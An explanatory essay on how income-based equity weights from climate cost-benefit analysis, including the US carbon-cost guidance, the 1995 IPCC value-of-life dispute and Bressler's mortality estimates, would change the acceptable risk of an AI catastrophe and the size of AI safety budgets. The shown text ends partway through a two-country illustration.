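# Income-based equity weights across countries in cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe

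## How income weights enter a cost-benefit test of AI risk

Equity weights are multipliers that economists apply to people's monetary gains and losses before adding them up. The multiplier rises as income falls, because an extra dollar does more for a poorer person. Climate economists have argued for about thirty years over whether to use such weights across countries when they estimate the harm from carbon emissions. The same question now arises in deciding how much risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) the world should accept in return for faster economic growth.

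Economic models usually have one imaginary planner decide how much AI risk to accept. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the sake of growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. The planner acts for humankind as a whole, but countries are in different positions. An AI catastrophe that ends humanity reaches every country, including those that never built or wanted the technology, while the income from AI may stay largely with the countries that own it.

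*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AI that matches human abilities. Each rival loses D in a catastrophe, whichever of them deployed the system, so society loses 2D, but a self-interested rival counts only its own D. Adding the two losses is straightforward when the rivals are alike, but if one has ten times the other's income, the total depends on how much a dollar is worth to each.

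Climate economics is the natural source for a method because it is the most developed attempt to add up one global harm across unequal countries. Carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so a ton emitted anywhere does damage everywhere. Economists summarize that damage in a single figure, the social cost of carbon. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates of this figure. Almost 40% of the studies from 2000 to 2005 used some form of equity weight, against fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. The method is well developed but now little used, and it needs some adapting for AI. One more ton of carbon slightly increases a harm that falls mostly on poor regions, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, and the main uncertainty about distribution is how AI's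 gains would be divided among countries.

### Adding up dollars without weights

In ordinary, unweighted cost-benefit analysis, the analyst estimates the change in present income that each person would find exactly as good or as bad as the policy. The analyst adds these sums at face value, and the policy passes if the total is positive. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, points out that the same sums give the same total whether the winners are rich and the losers poor or the other way round.

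Cost-benefit analysis measures risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that cut. In Adler's example, someone with a value of $3 million would pay about $3 to reduce their risk by one in a million. Richer people can pay more, so without income weights their survival counts for more.

The usual defence of adding dollars this way is the compensation test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever do. The test is attractive because it doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, describe a policy that gains a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodial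 worker $90. It passes because the attorney could give the worker $90 and keep $10. The test doesn't show whether the policy increases their combined well-being, a question it was designed to avoid. Critics also object that the winners seldom compensate the losers.

### Deriving the weight

Anyone who does want to compare the attorney's gain with the custodian's loss needs a curve that relates consumption to well-being, or utility. Economists mostly assume that everyone has the same curve, and give it this form, where c is a person's yearly consumption:

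u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

The parameter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. It measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. The slope of the curve, which is the utility that one more dollar brings, is c^(−η). Divide that slope by the slope at some chosen reference income and the result is the equity weight:

w = (reference income / own income)^η

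The simple models behind the formula treat income and consumption as the same thing.

Zito Guerriero and colleagues illustrate income weights with two people, one living on $100 a year and the other on $10,000. With η at 1, a loss of $10 to the first is as bad as a loss of $1,000 to the second, since each loses a tenth of what they have. If $10,000 is the reference income, the poorer person's weight is 100, which turns the $10 loss into $1,000. At η = 0 every weight is one, so the analysis uses unweighted dollars. At η = 2 the poorer person's weight is 10,000, so the same $10 loss counts as $100,000, ten times the richer person's yearly consumption. As η grows without limit, only the poorest person matters. According to Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), typical values of η lie between 1 and 2, a range that takes the poorer person's weight in this example from 100 to 10,000.

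Raising the reference income multiplies every weighted gain and loss by the same factor, so the ratio of gains to losses doesn't change. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference income to choosing a unit, provided that the weights on all costs and benefits use the same one.

Economists often estimate η from the gambles people accept or refuse, because the same curvature that makes a dollar worth less to the rich also makes a person reluctant to risk a large loss for an equal gain. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, calls that inference logically flawed, because choices show which of two options a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose one utility curve predicts every gamble a person takes. A second measure of well-being that always rises with the expected value of the first, but not in proportion to it, ranks the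 gambles in the same order yet has different slopes.

An economist can assume that people are neutral toward risk in well-being itself, in which case the curve that explains their choices between gambles also measures how well off they are. Methods that don't use gambles need their own assumptions. Estimates from life-satisfaction surveys, for example, assume that a step from six to seven out of ten means the same to everyone. Hammitt concludes that someone has to choose the weights by judgment. It therefore seems right to test a range of values for η, and to distrust any conclusion about AI that holds at 1 but reverses at 1.5.

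### Correcting the dollar and favouring the worse off

There are two reasons to give a poor person's dollar a larger weight. The first is the factual claim that a dollar buys more well-being for a poor person than for a rich one. The second is prioritarianism, the moral view that the same gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

Adler separates the two by writing the full weight as a product of two factors. The first is the marginal utility of money, and a utilitarian, who adds up well-being, uses only this factor. The second is the moral value of a little more well-being for that person, which falls as the person's well-being rises. In Adler's example, Jim goes from 10 units of well-being to 11 while Sue goes from 30 to 25. These changes are already measured in well-being rather than dollars, so the first factor isn't needed. A utilitarian rejects the change because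 Sue loses more than Jim gains, but a prioritarian accepts it if the parameter for aversion to inequality is above about 1.6.

Adler also calculates how the second factor changes the weight on a dollar, comparing a person on $20,000 a year with one on $100,000. With η at 1, correcting only for how much a dollar is worth to each person gives the poorer person's dollar about 5 times the weight of the richer person's. Adding a moderate priority for the worse off (inequality aversion of 1, with life just worth living at $1,000 a year) raises this ratio to 7.7, and doubling the inequality aversion raises it to 11.9.

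The terms for these weights are used inconsistently. Acland and Greenberg use "utility-weights" for weights that only correct for the falling value of money as income rises, and "equity-weights" for those that also give priority to the poor. They want analysts to apply only the correction and leave the moral judgment about priority to decision makers who answer to voters. Climate economists generally use "equity weights" for both. Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the formula alone doesn't show which kind is meant, because the same curve can describe how well-being rises with consumption or can also include a preference for helping the poor. One analyst might use an η of 1.5 as an estimate of how fast money loses its value, while another might reach the same number by starting from a logarithmic curve (η = 1) and adding some priority for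 the poor.

The difference between utilitarian and prioritarian weights matters in practice when death is among the outcomes. Adding a constant to everyone's utility changes the ratios between prioritarian weights for dollars but not between utilitarian ones. Prioritarian weights depend on how well off each person is in absolute terms, so they need a true zero, which Adler places at a life barely worth living.

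### The weighted test for a small gain

Suppose that country i has n people, each consuming c a year. Going ahead with AI adds a small amount b to each person's yearly consumption for good, and with probability δ (delta) it kills everyone at once. Put the utility of being dead at zero. Each person then gains b times the slope of the utility curve, and loses δ times the whole utility of being alive. Adding this up over everyone and dividing by the slope at the reference income gives the test. Go ahead if

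Σ n·w·b ≥ δ · Σ n·w·V

where Σ stands for the sum over countries and V = u(c)/u′(c) is the utility of a year alive divided by the utility of a dollar. V is thus the money value that a person puts on a year of survival. In words, the weighted sum of the gains has to be at least the risk times the weighted sum of the money values that people put on their survival. The value of δ at which the two sides are equal is the risk cutoff, δ*. Setting every w to one gives the unweighted test. The weights belong on both sides: an analyst who applied them to the lives and left the extra income in plain dollars would be adding up two different units.

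If everyone is identical, the test reduces to a rule from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which models the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk. Under this rule, using AI is worthwhile as long as δ times v(c) is no more than the proportional gain in consumption, where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Yearly figures are enough because extinction is permanent and so is the extra consumption if people survive, so population and discounting scale both sides equally and cancel.

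Income weights are an approximation for small changes, because each weight is the slope of the utility curve at a person's present income, and the curve flattens as the person gets richer. Under logarithmic utility, doubling consumption adds 0.69 units of utility, but the weight at the starting income would give 1. For larger changes, Hammitt uses the average slope over the interval. Forecasts for AI involve far more than a doubling, so it is simpler to drop the weights and compare utilities directly. Going ahead is justified if (1 − δ) times total utility with the gains is at least total utility without them. This comparison still values an extra dollar more when it goes to a poorer person, because it uses the same utility curve.

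### A world of two countries

This example illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers for a world with one rich country and one poor one. Consumption, c, is measured in units of $40,000 a year. Everyone has the utility function u(c) = 6 + ln c, and death has a utility of zero.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 4 |
| Consumption per person | 1 ($40,000) | 0.1 ($4,000) |
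| Utility of a year alive | 6 | 3.7 |
| Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | 6 | 3.7 |
| The same value in dollars | $240,000 | about $14,800 |
| Equity weight at η = 1, rich country as reference | 1 | 10 |

The 6 comes from Jones, who starts from a value of statistical life of around $10 million for an American aged 40 with 40 years left to live. That is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption equals utility itself, because the slope 1/c times c is one. The poor country's figure is then 6 + ln 0.1, or about 3.7.

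Four-fifths of the people in this world live in the poor country, but the rich country accounts for about 71% of consumption. Everyone within a country has the same income. Prest and colleagues make a similar simplification when they weight climate damages country by country, and expect that weighting at a finer level would probably make the effect larger.

The 3.7 is less reliable than the 6 because it is extrapolated to lower incomes from a curve fitted to one American number, not based on what people in poor countries pay or say. The same curve implies that life is no better than death at an income of about $99 a year, a tenth of the lower of the two thresholds that Adler tries. A person on $4,000 is well above either figure, but the curve is plainly a poor guide at very low incomes.

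With logarithmic utility, an η of 1 exactly corrects for the difference in what a dollar is worth to people in the rich and poor countries. Anyone who keeps this utility curve and weights the poor country's gains by more than 10 is therefore also giving priority to the worse off, whether or not they intend to.

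## The US carbon-cost estimate and the choice of reference income

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a new edition of Circular A-4, its guide for federal agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations. The new edition allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income. A month later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its social cost of carbon at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, without weights. Prest and colleagues calculated that weighting with OMB's suggested η of 1.4 would raise that figure to more than $1,300.

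The guideline used the US median income as its reference. A group with half that income got a weight of about 2.6, and a country with a third of US income per head would get nearly 5. Agencies could leave the weights out, but an agency that used them had to apply them to every cost and benefit. OMB gave no specific instructions for harm abroad, so Prest and colleagues extended the formula to other countries and kept US income as the reference. They used GIVE, one of the three climate models behind the EPA's figure. Without weights, GIVE's estimate is $185, close to the EPA's average for the three models.

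The $1,300 estimate differs from the $190 estimate in how it discounts the future as well as in its equity weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, Prest and colleagues compared estimates with and without them while holding the discounting fixed. At η = 1.4, weighting alone multiplies the estimate by nearly 8. The factor is roughly 4 to 10 for values of η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 at η = 2. Both 1.5 and 2 are ordinary choices of η, but the weighting effect is about two and a half times as large at 2 as at 1.5.

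The dollar figure also depends on how heavily the analyst discounts future well-being only because it lies in the future. The estimate of more than $1,300 assumes a rate of 0.1% a year; at 1.5%, it falls to $400. The 0.1% rate comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain that it represents the annual chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to the climate, which amounts to 9.5% over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six would raise the rate to about 0.18%. An analyst who takes AI risk seriously should therefore put a somewhat lower value on distant climate damage.

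### Why almost every weight exceeds one

For a regulation that affects only Americans, weights anchored on the US median income partly cancel out, because half the population has a weight above one and half has a weight below one. But carbon emissions cause damage worldwide, and the US median income is above the 90th percentile of world income, so more than 90% of the people affected have weights above one.

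The weights also rise steeply as income falls. In the two-country world of the previous section, the poor country has a tenth of the rich country's income, so its weight is 25 at η = 1.4, compared with 10 at η = 1. Climate damage tends to fall more heavily on poor countries, which raises the weighted total further.

Extinction from AI would affect the same world population. Expressing that loss in dollars at US reference income would again give most people a weight above one. The total would look very large, partly because US income was chosen as the reference.

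### Why the estimate falls before it rises

As η increases from zero, the weighted cost of carbon first falls and then rises. Prest and colleagues attribute this U shape to η's different roles in the model. The parameter sets the aversion to risk, the discount on damage to future people who will be richer, and the weight on damage to people poorer than Americans are now.

Two hypothetical losses show the same pattern. Someone in the future with four times today's US median income loses $100, and someone with a quarter of that median loses $10.

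| η | Weighted loss to the richer person | Weighted loss to the poorer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| 1 | $25 | $40 | $65 |
| 1.5 | $12.50 | $80 | $92.50 |
| 2 | $6.25 | $160 | $166.25 |

When η is low, the larger loss makes up most of the weighted total. Its weighted value falls as η rises because the person bearing it is rich, and at high η the smaller loss to the poorer person makes up most of the total. The turning point depends on the sizes of the losses and on how far each person's income is from the reference.

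The same two effects apply to AI's gains. A higher η lowers the value of later gains to people whom AI has already made rich and raises the value of gains to people who are still poor. Whether more aversion to inequality favours or opposes AI therefore depends on who gets the income and when.

### Moving the reference income

OMB's choice of US median income as the reference greatly affects the reported number. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009), in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that estimates differ by two orders of magnitude depending on which region's income is the reference.

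A gap that large is unsurprising, because moving the reference from income A to income B multiplies every weighted sum by (B/A)^η. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) lists 2014 output per person, adjusted for local prices, as $51,011 in the United States and $2,841 in sub-Saharan Africa, a ratio of about 18. Moving from the African reference to the American one therefore multiplies a damage estimate by 18 at η = 1, 57 at η = 1.4 and 322 at η = 2. Some climate models convert incomes at market exchange rates instead, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries further.

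Anthoff and colleagues also found that weighting can change the sign of an estimate. Suppose a tonne of carbon saves a rich region $12 in heating and costs a poor region $5 in lost crops. Without weights, the world gains $7. If the rich region's weight is 1 and the poor region's is 10, the weighted result is a loss of $38. The choice of reference income can't change the sign, because it only multiplies the whole sum by a positive number.

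The choice of reference income cannot change a decision if the analyst weights costs and damages alike. At η = 1.4, using an American reference instead of an African one multiplies both by 57. The choice can cause errors when someone compares a weighted damage figure from one study with an unweighted budget in dollars.

### A safety budget in plain dollars

The two-country world shows how this mistake could arise with AI. If it has five people, one rich and four poor, losing everyone for a year reduces utility by 6 + 4 × 3.7, or 20.8, units. With logarithmic utility, one unit is worth a year's consumption at the reference income. At the rich country's reference income, the loss is 20.8 times $40,000, or about $832,000. At the poor country's, it is 20.8 times $4,000, or about $83,200, which is 2.08 in units of $40,000. The unweighted sum of the five people's own valuations is about $299,000.

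A budget to set against these figures comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones imagines a society of identical people who face a single moment of extinction risk ten years from now. In the baseline case the risk is 1% if they do nothing, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending equal to one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If s is the share of GDP that they spend each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

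δ(s) = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones again values a life at $10 million and counts only the present generation. In the baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, typically where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

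The baseline result seems inconsistent with its own inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and spending it removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. To someone with a $10 million value of life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost covers all ten years, even the first dollar is worth spending only if spending can remove at least about 1.2 percentage points of risk, which is more than the half point in the baseline. The removable risk could well be that large. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for large budgets then depends on a risk higher than 1%.

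Growiec and Prettner reach a similar scale with a different method. Even with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove existential risk with certainty. The figure is therefore of little help in deciding how much to spend on safety research that might not work.

The illustration uses Jones's more modest conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Total consumption in the five-person world is $56,000, so spending 1% of it for ten years costs $5,600. By Jones's formula, that spending lowers the extinction risk by about 0.034 percentage points. The risk arrives after ten years, when Jones's typical 40-year-old has 30 years left. Without discounting, the expected benefit is 0.034% of 30 years of life for each person.

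That benefit comes to about $8,400 at the rich country's reference income and about $840 at the poor country's. The $5,600 budget therefore looks worthwhile in the first case and wasteful in the second, although the risk, the people and the spending are the same. The comparison is wrong because it weighted the lives but not the budget.

Weighting the budget requires knowing who pays it.

| Who pays | Reference income | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Benefit divided by cost |
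|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 1% of income | Rich country | $8,400 | $20,000 | 0.42 |
| Everyone gives 1% of income | Poor country | $840 | $2,000 | 0.42 |
| The rich person pays for everything | Rich country | $8,400 | $5,600 | 1.5 |
| The rich person pays for everything | Poor country | $840 | $560 | 1.5 |

The reference income no longer affects whether the program passes, but who pays for it does. The program passes if the rich person pays, but fails if all five people give the same share of their income, because the four poor people's $40 a year is worth as much to them as $400 is to the rich person.

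An analyst can leave costs in unweighted dollars only if the people who pay them have the reference income. This is why Prest and colleagues consider US income an appropriate reference for a carbon cost that agencies will compare with regulatory costs in the United States. Similarly, an estimate of the cost of AI extinction that uses US reference income could guide how much typical Americans should pay for safety. But it would overstate how much a fund with equal percentage contributions from every country should spend, unless the analyst weighted the contributions too.

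### One parameter for risk, time and inequality

OMB's analysts took their figure of 1.4 from a survey of evidence that included people's observed aversion to risk and their preferences between present and future consumption. Hammitt's objection to inferring well-being from gambles applies to the evidence on risk.

Evidence from saving relies on a formula associated with the economist Frank Ramsey:

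r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on future consumption, ρ is the rate at which people discount future well-being just because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If people are content to save at 3% interest while their consumption grows by 2% a year, then η is 1 when ρ is 1%, but 1.45 when ρ is 0.1%. The same saving behaviour can therefore imply quite different equity weights, depending on how impatient the analyst thinks people are.

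Other economists try to measure attitudes to inequality directly. Anthoff and Emmerling cite estimates based on income tax schedules and charitable giving. The degree to which a government taxes the rich at higher rates gives some indication of how it values a dollar to richer and poorer people. These estimates differ greatly from those based on saving, and Anthoff and Emmerling see no theoretical reason why the two should agree. Tax schedules are also a limited guide to weights across countries, because they reflect how a country treats its own citizens.

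The case for a single number is consistency. Climate economists discount damage to future people partly because those people will probably be richer, so a dollar will do less for them. If that reasoning holds for a rich person in 2100, it should also hold for a rich person today. Yet according to Zito Guerriero and colleagues, most estimates of the carbon cost use average world consumption at each date, so they account for differences in income between generations but not between countries.

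The consistency argument seems right insofar as η describes how consumption affects well-being. That relationship shouldn't depend on whether the people being compared live in different countries or different decades. The argument is weaker when η also includes a moral preference for equality, or when it is estimated from behaviour that also reflects impatience and caution. An analyst might then reasonably want separate values of η for comparisons between countries and over time, but should explain which consideration each value represents.

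Anthoff and Emmerling do this by replacing the unequal incomes of the world's regions at each date with a single "equally distributed equivalent", the consumption level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. This level depends on γ, which measures aversion to inequality between regions and differs from the γ in Jones's model of growth and extinction. They then add up the equivalents over time, using η.

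In the two-country world, average consumption is $11,200. At γ = 0 the equivalent is also $11,200, because inequality doesn't matter. It falls to about $7,300 at γ = 0.7, the value Anthoff and Emmerling take from the literature to measure inequality between countries, and to about $6,300 at γ = 1. Setting γ equal to η gives ordinary equity weights, and setting it to zero removes them.

The separation also changes the discounting. Under ordinary equity weights, a region's own growth determines how quickly its future losses are discounted. When γ is lower than η, the discount depends partly on world growth, so losses in a poor, fast-growing region are discounted less than they would be if only its own growth counted.

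Anthoff and Emmerling's central estimate is that their weighting raises the carbon cost from a US perspective by a factor of about 2.5, compared with nearly 8 in GIVE. They used two older climate models, so the different weighting method probably explains only part of the gap. Still, lower inequality aversion has a strong effect by itself. Reducing the exponent from 1.4 to 0.7 lowers the weight on a country with a tenth of US income from 25 to 5.

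Finer data can change the weighted figure too. Anthoff and colleagues found that estimates could more than double when they added up damage by country instead of by larger region. But Anthoff and Emmerling show that inequality inside a region makes no difference if losses are proportional to income and both γ and η are 1, since everyone there loses the same fraction of their income. If losses are instead equal in dollars, the poorest people in a region lose a larger fraction, and averaging over the region hides this. A model of AI that treats each country as one average person could miss job losses among its poor in the same way.

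### What governments do now

The US guideline applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the guideline and bring back the 2003 edition. OMB issued a memorandum to that effect on 12 February, according to the White House list of its memoranda. The list, which runs to 24 June 2026, contains no new replacement for Circular A-4.

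Under the 2003 edition, agencies gave some thought to who gains and who loses, but Prest and colleagues note that this was often a qualitative discussion at most. They also report that, as of August 2024, the US government had never used distributional weights in a cost-benefit analysis. The figure of more than $1,300 is therefore what OMB's formula would imply, and it never became an official US estimate.

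In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, issued guidance that also revoked the unweighted $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Clark told agencies that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, according to Argus Media. Where a law does require a value, agencies should count only domestic effects unless the law demands more.

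Some of the opposition to the 2023 guideline came from within the profession. Kenkel (2025), who had commented on the draft, objected that it departed from standard benefit-cost analysis but accepted that some of the revisions modernized the older guidance.

Germany has gone further with equity weighting than the United States ever did. In August 2024, Prest and colleagues described its government as using equity weights in its official carbon cost, with German income as the reference. They found that weighting had raised the German estimate by roughly the same factor as their own. The United Kingdom allowed distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis at the time. According to Anthoff and Emmerling, it had also used an equity-weighted carbon cost in the early 2000s, when it first brought such a figure into its regulatory process.

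Academic studies of the carbon cost have largely abandoned equity weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that economists commonly defend this by appealing to the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test. Many of them would rather address inequality through other policies than through the price of carbon.

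## The price of a death in rich and poor countries

Deaths make up half or more of the damage in the newest estimates of the carbon cost, as Bressler (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*. Most of those deaths happen in poor countries, so the estimates depend heavily on the monetary value economists assign to a death there. Disagreement over that value caused a diplomatic row in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, was preparing its second major report.

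### The dispute of 1995

One chapter of the report, whose authors included the economists David Pearce, Sam Fankhauser and Richard Tol, put the yearly damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output. *Global row over value of human life*, by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), reported that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The values reflected what people in each place were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) gave the figures in pounds: £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries.

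India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, attacked the method in a March 1995 letter to other ministers, reproduced in full in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1995). Nath rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to the victim's income. He argued that developing countries had not caused climate change, and that converting their losses into US dollars at market exchange rates made those losses look small. In July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter at a meeting in Geneva. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one.

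The objectors also feared that governments would use the total to justify not cutting emissions. Aubrey Meyer, who led the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, pointed out that cuts might cost more than 2% of world output, so doing nothing could look cheaper on the chapter's figures. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for inaction.

*A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) valued every life at $1.5 million and put the damage in 2050 at between 12% and 130% of world output. Equal values for lives explain only part of the difference, because the paper also priced other losses, such as wetlands, at rich-country rates and allowed for more warming and more causes of death. Meyer and Cooper objected mainly to the chapter's practice of measuring a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. They thought economists should ask how much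 compensation people would demand for accepting the harm, an amount that a low income doesn't limit.

David Pearce refused to revise the work and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said that a common value might be legitimate, but that the IPCC hadn't asked for one and that averaging the values would barely change the overall conclusions. He saw no scientific basis for giving every life the rich-country value.

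The disputed chapter had already noted a possible remedy. If the value of a life is proportional to income and the weights are inversely proportional to income, weighted lives have the same value everywhere. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) developed this into a general reply in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, proposing to keep each country's own values and multiply them by an equity weight when adding them up. The weight would come from an explicit utility curve and an explicit view about inequality. Weighting could raise the damage total considerably, although some choices lowered it. They also found that one common value per life fits many reasonable views about welfare but conflicts with others.

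The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites the same article for the estimate that using a global average value could raise the cost of deaths as much as fivefold. David Pearce had expected the choice of value to matter little, though he was speaking of the chapter's conclusions as a whole. In a second reply, *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (1998), the same three economists accepted that the damage figures were quite sensitive to the weights and to the choice between payment and compensation.

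Governments eventually approved a reworded summary, but the chapter's text on the value of life did not change. According to the approved *Summary for Policymakers*, an analyst can separate efficiency from equity only if institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs of climate change. This condition is much stricter than the compensation test. The IPCC's next report, in 2001, recommended using the same value of life for all countries.

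### Carrying a value from one country to another

No one has measured what people pay for safety in every country, so economists usually start from an American figure and scale it by income:

value of a life in country i = US value × (income in country i / US income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, roughly the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. The EPA started from $10.05 million for an American in 2020 and set e at 1, which makes the value proportional to income. A life in a country with a tenth of US income is then valued at about $1 million, or about $320,000 if e is 1.5. Bressler cites three reviews, published between 2017 and 2019, that present an elasticity of 1 as a standard estimate for policy analysis.

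Equity weights pull in the opposite direction. The money value of a life varies as income^e and the weight varies as income^(−η), so the weighted value of a life varies as

income^e × income^(−η) = income^(e − η)

Lives count equally in rich and poor countries only if e equals η. A poor person's life counts for less than a rich person's, even after weighting, if e is larger than η, and for more if e is smaller. The table gives the weight of a life at a tenth of the reference income, where a life at the reference income counts as 1.

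| | No weights (η = 0) | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| e = 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| e = 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 3.2 |

The 2.5 comes from combining the EPA's e of 1 with OMB's η of 1.4. The poorer person would pay a tenth as much for the same reduction in risk, but each dollar has a weight of about 25.

Few people who want lives to count equally would choose that result, and it is hard to reconcile with everyone having the same utility curve. If surviving a year is worth the utility of living it, and a higher income makes a year better, then a poor person's year can't be worth more than a rich person's. On any such curve, e is larger than η. In the two-country world, η is 1 and the values of $240,000 and $14,800 for a year of life imply an e of about 1.2. Combining an e of 1 with an η of 1.4 therefore suggests that one number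 is wrong, or that the 1.4 includes some moral priority for the poor. The EPA may have overestimated what people in poor countries would pay, or OMB may have overestimated how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

### Bressler's estimates

Bressler's study is the most detailed test of how much these choices matter for carbon. The model covers 184 countries up to 2300, and Bressler ran it 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty about emissions, growth, the climate and the damage from warming. Bressler counts deaths from heat, subtracts the deaths from cold that warming prevents, and assumes that people cope better with heat as they grow richer. The model also includes losses related to farming, energy use and rising seas.

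On average, every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025, about what 5.7 Americans emit in their lifetimes, cause one extra death. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries suffer 83% of the deaths. Europe suffers 2%, and Niger alone has nearly twice as many deaths as Europe.

Under the EPA's unweighted method, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, and the average European death counts as much as 29 in Niger. The US government has never valued American lives by income. It gives each the same value, and Britain does the same for its own population. Bressler believes the EPA's 2023 estimate was the first US regulatory analysis to put an explicit money value on deaths abroad. The Trump administration reversed it in 2025, starting with an executive order in January (Kemp and Van Doren 2025, *How Should We Value the Future?*).

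Bressler calculated the carbon cost under several ways of valuing the same physical harm, with η at 1.4 and future well-being discounted at 0.2% a year.

| Method | Reference income | Carbon cost per tonne | Part due to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own willingness to pay | none | $237 | $145 |
| One common value for all lives | none | $380 | $287 |
| Income weights | World average | $574 | $438 |
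| Income weights | US average | $3,567 | $2,723 |
| Income weights plus priority for the worse off | World average | $2,095 | $1,936 |
| Income weights plus priority for the worse off | US average | $11,839 | $10,880 |

The common value is the world's average willingness to pay. Using it doubles the cost of deaths but leaves the other damage, about $93, unweighted. Income weights also raise the value of lost crops and flooded land in poor countries. When Bressler set η to 1, equal to e, the cost of deaths was $381 with either the common value or income weights based on world-average income, as the formula predicts.

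The carbon cost rises fifty-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but only with both prioritarian weights and US income as the reference. Income weights alone raise it 15-fold, and much of that increase comes from using US income as the reference. Bressler considers world-average income the most direct comparison with the unweighted method. With that reference, income weights multiply the carbon cost by 2.4, and prioritarian weights multiply it by nearly 9.

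Bressler concludes that the method of valuing lives now matters more than the discount rate, long considered the most important choice in estimating the carbon cost. Replacing the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 discounting with the Stern Review's raises the unweighted figure from $72 to $317, a factor of 4.4. With world-average income as the reference, Bressler's conclusion holds for prioritarian weights but not for income weights alone. The prioritarian figure is also fragile because Bressler measures well-being from the World Bank's extreme poverty line, and the weight grows without limit as a country's income falls toward that line.

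### When a catastrophe kills everyone

An analyst could value deaths from an AI catastrophe at each person's own willingness to pay, at one common value, or at willingness to pay multiplied by an equity weight. The two-country world, with one rich person on $40,000 a year and four poor people on $4,000, shows how the choice affects the acceptable risk. To match the EPA's e of 1, suppose everyone values a year of life at six times their own yearly consumption, which is $240,000 for the rich person and $24,000 for each poor person. Suppose also that AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 1%.

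| Method | Value of the gain, per year | Value of all five lives, per year | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own willingness to pay | $560 | $336,000 | 0.17% |
| Common value at the average ($67,200) | $560 | $336,000 | 0.17% |
| Common value at the rich person's level ($240,000) | $560 | $1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Weighted willingness to pay, η = 1.4 | $4,419 | $2,651,000 | 0.17% |

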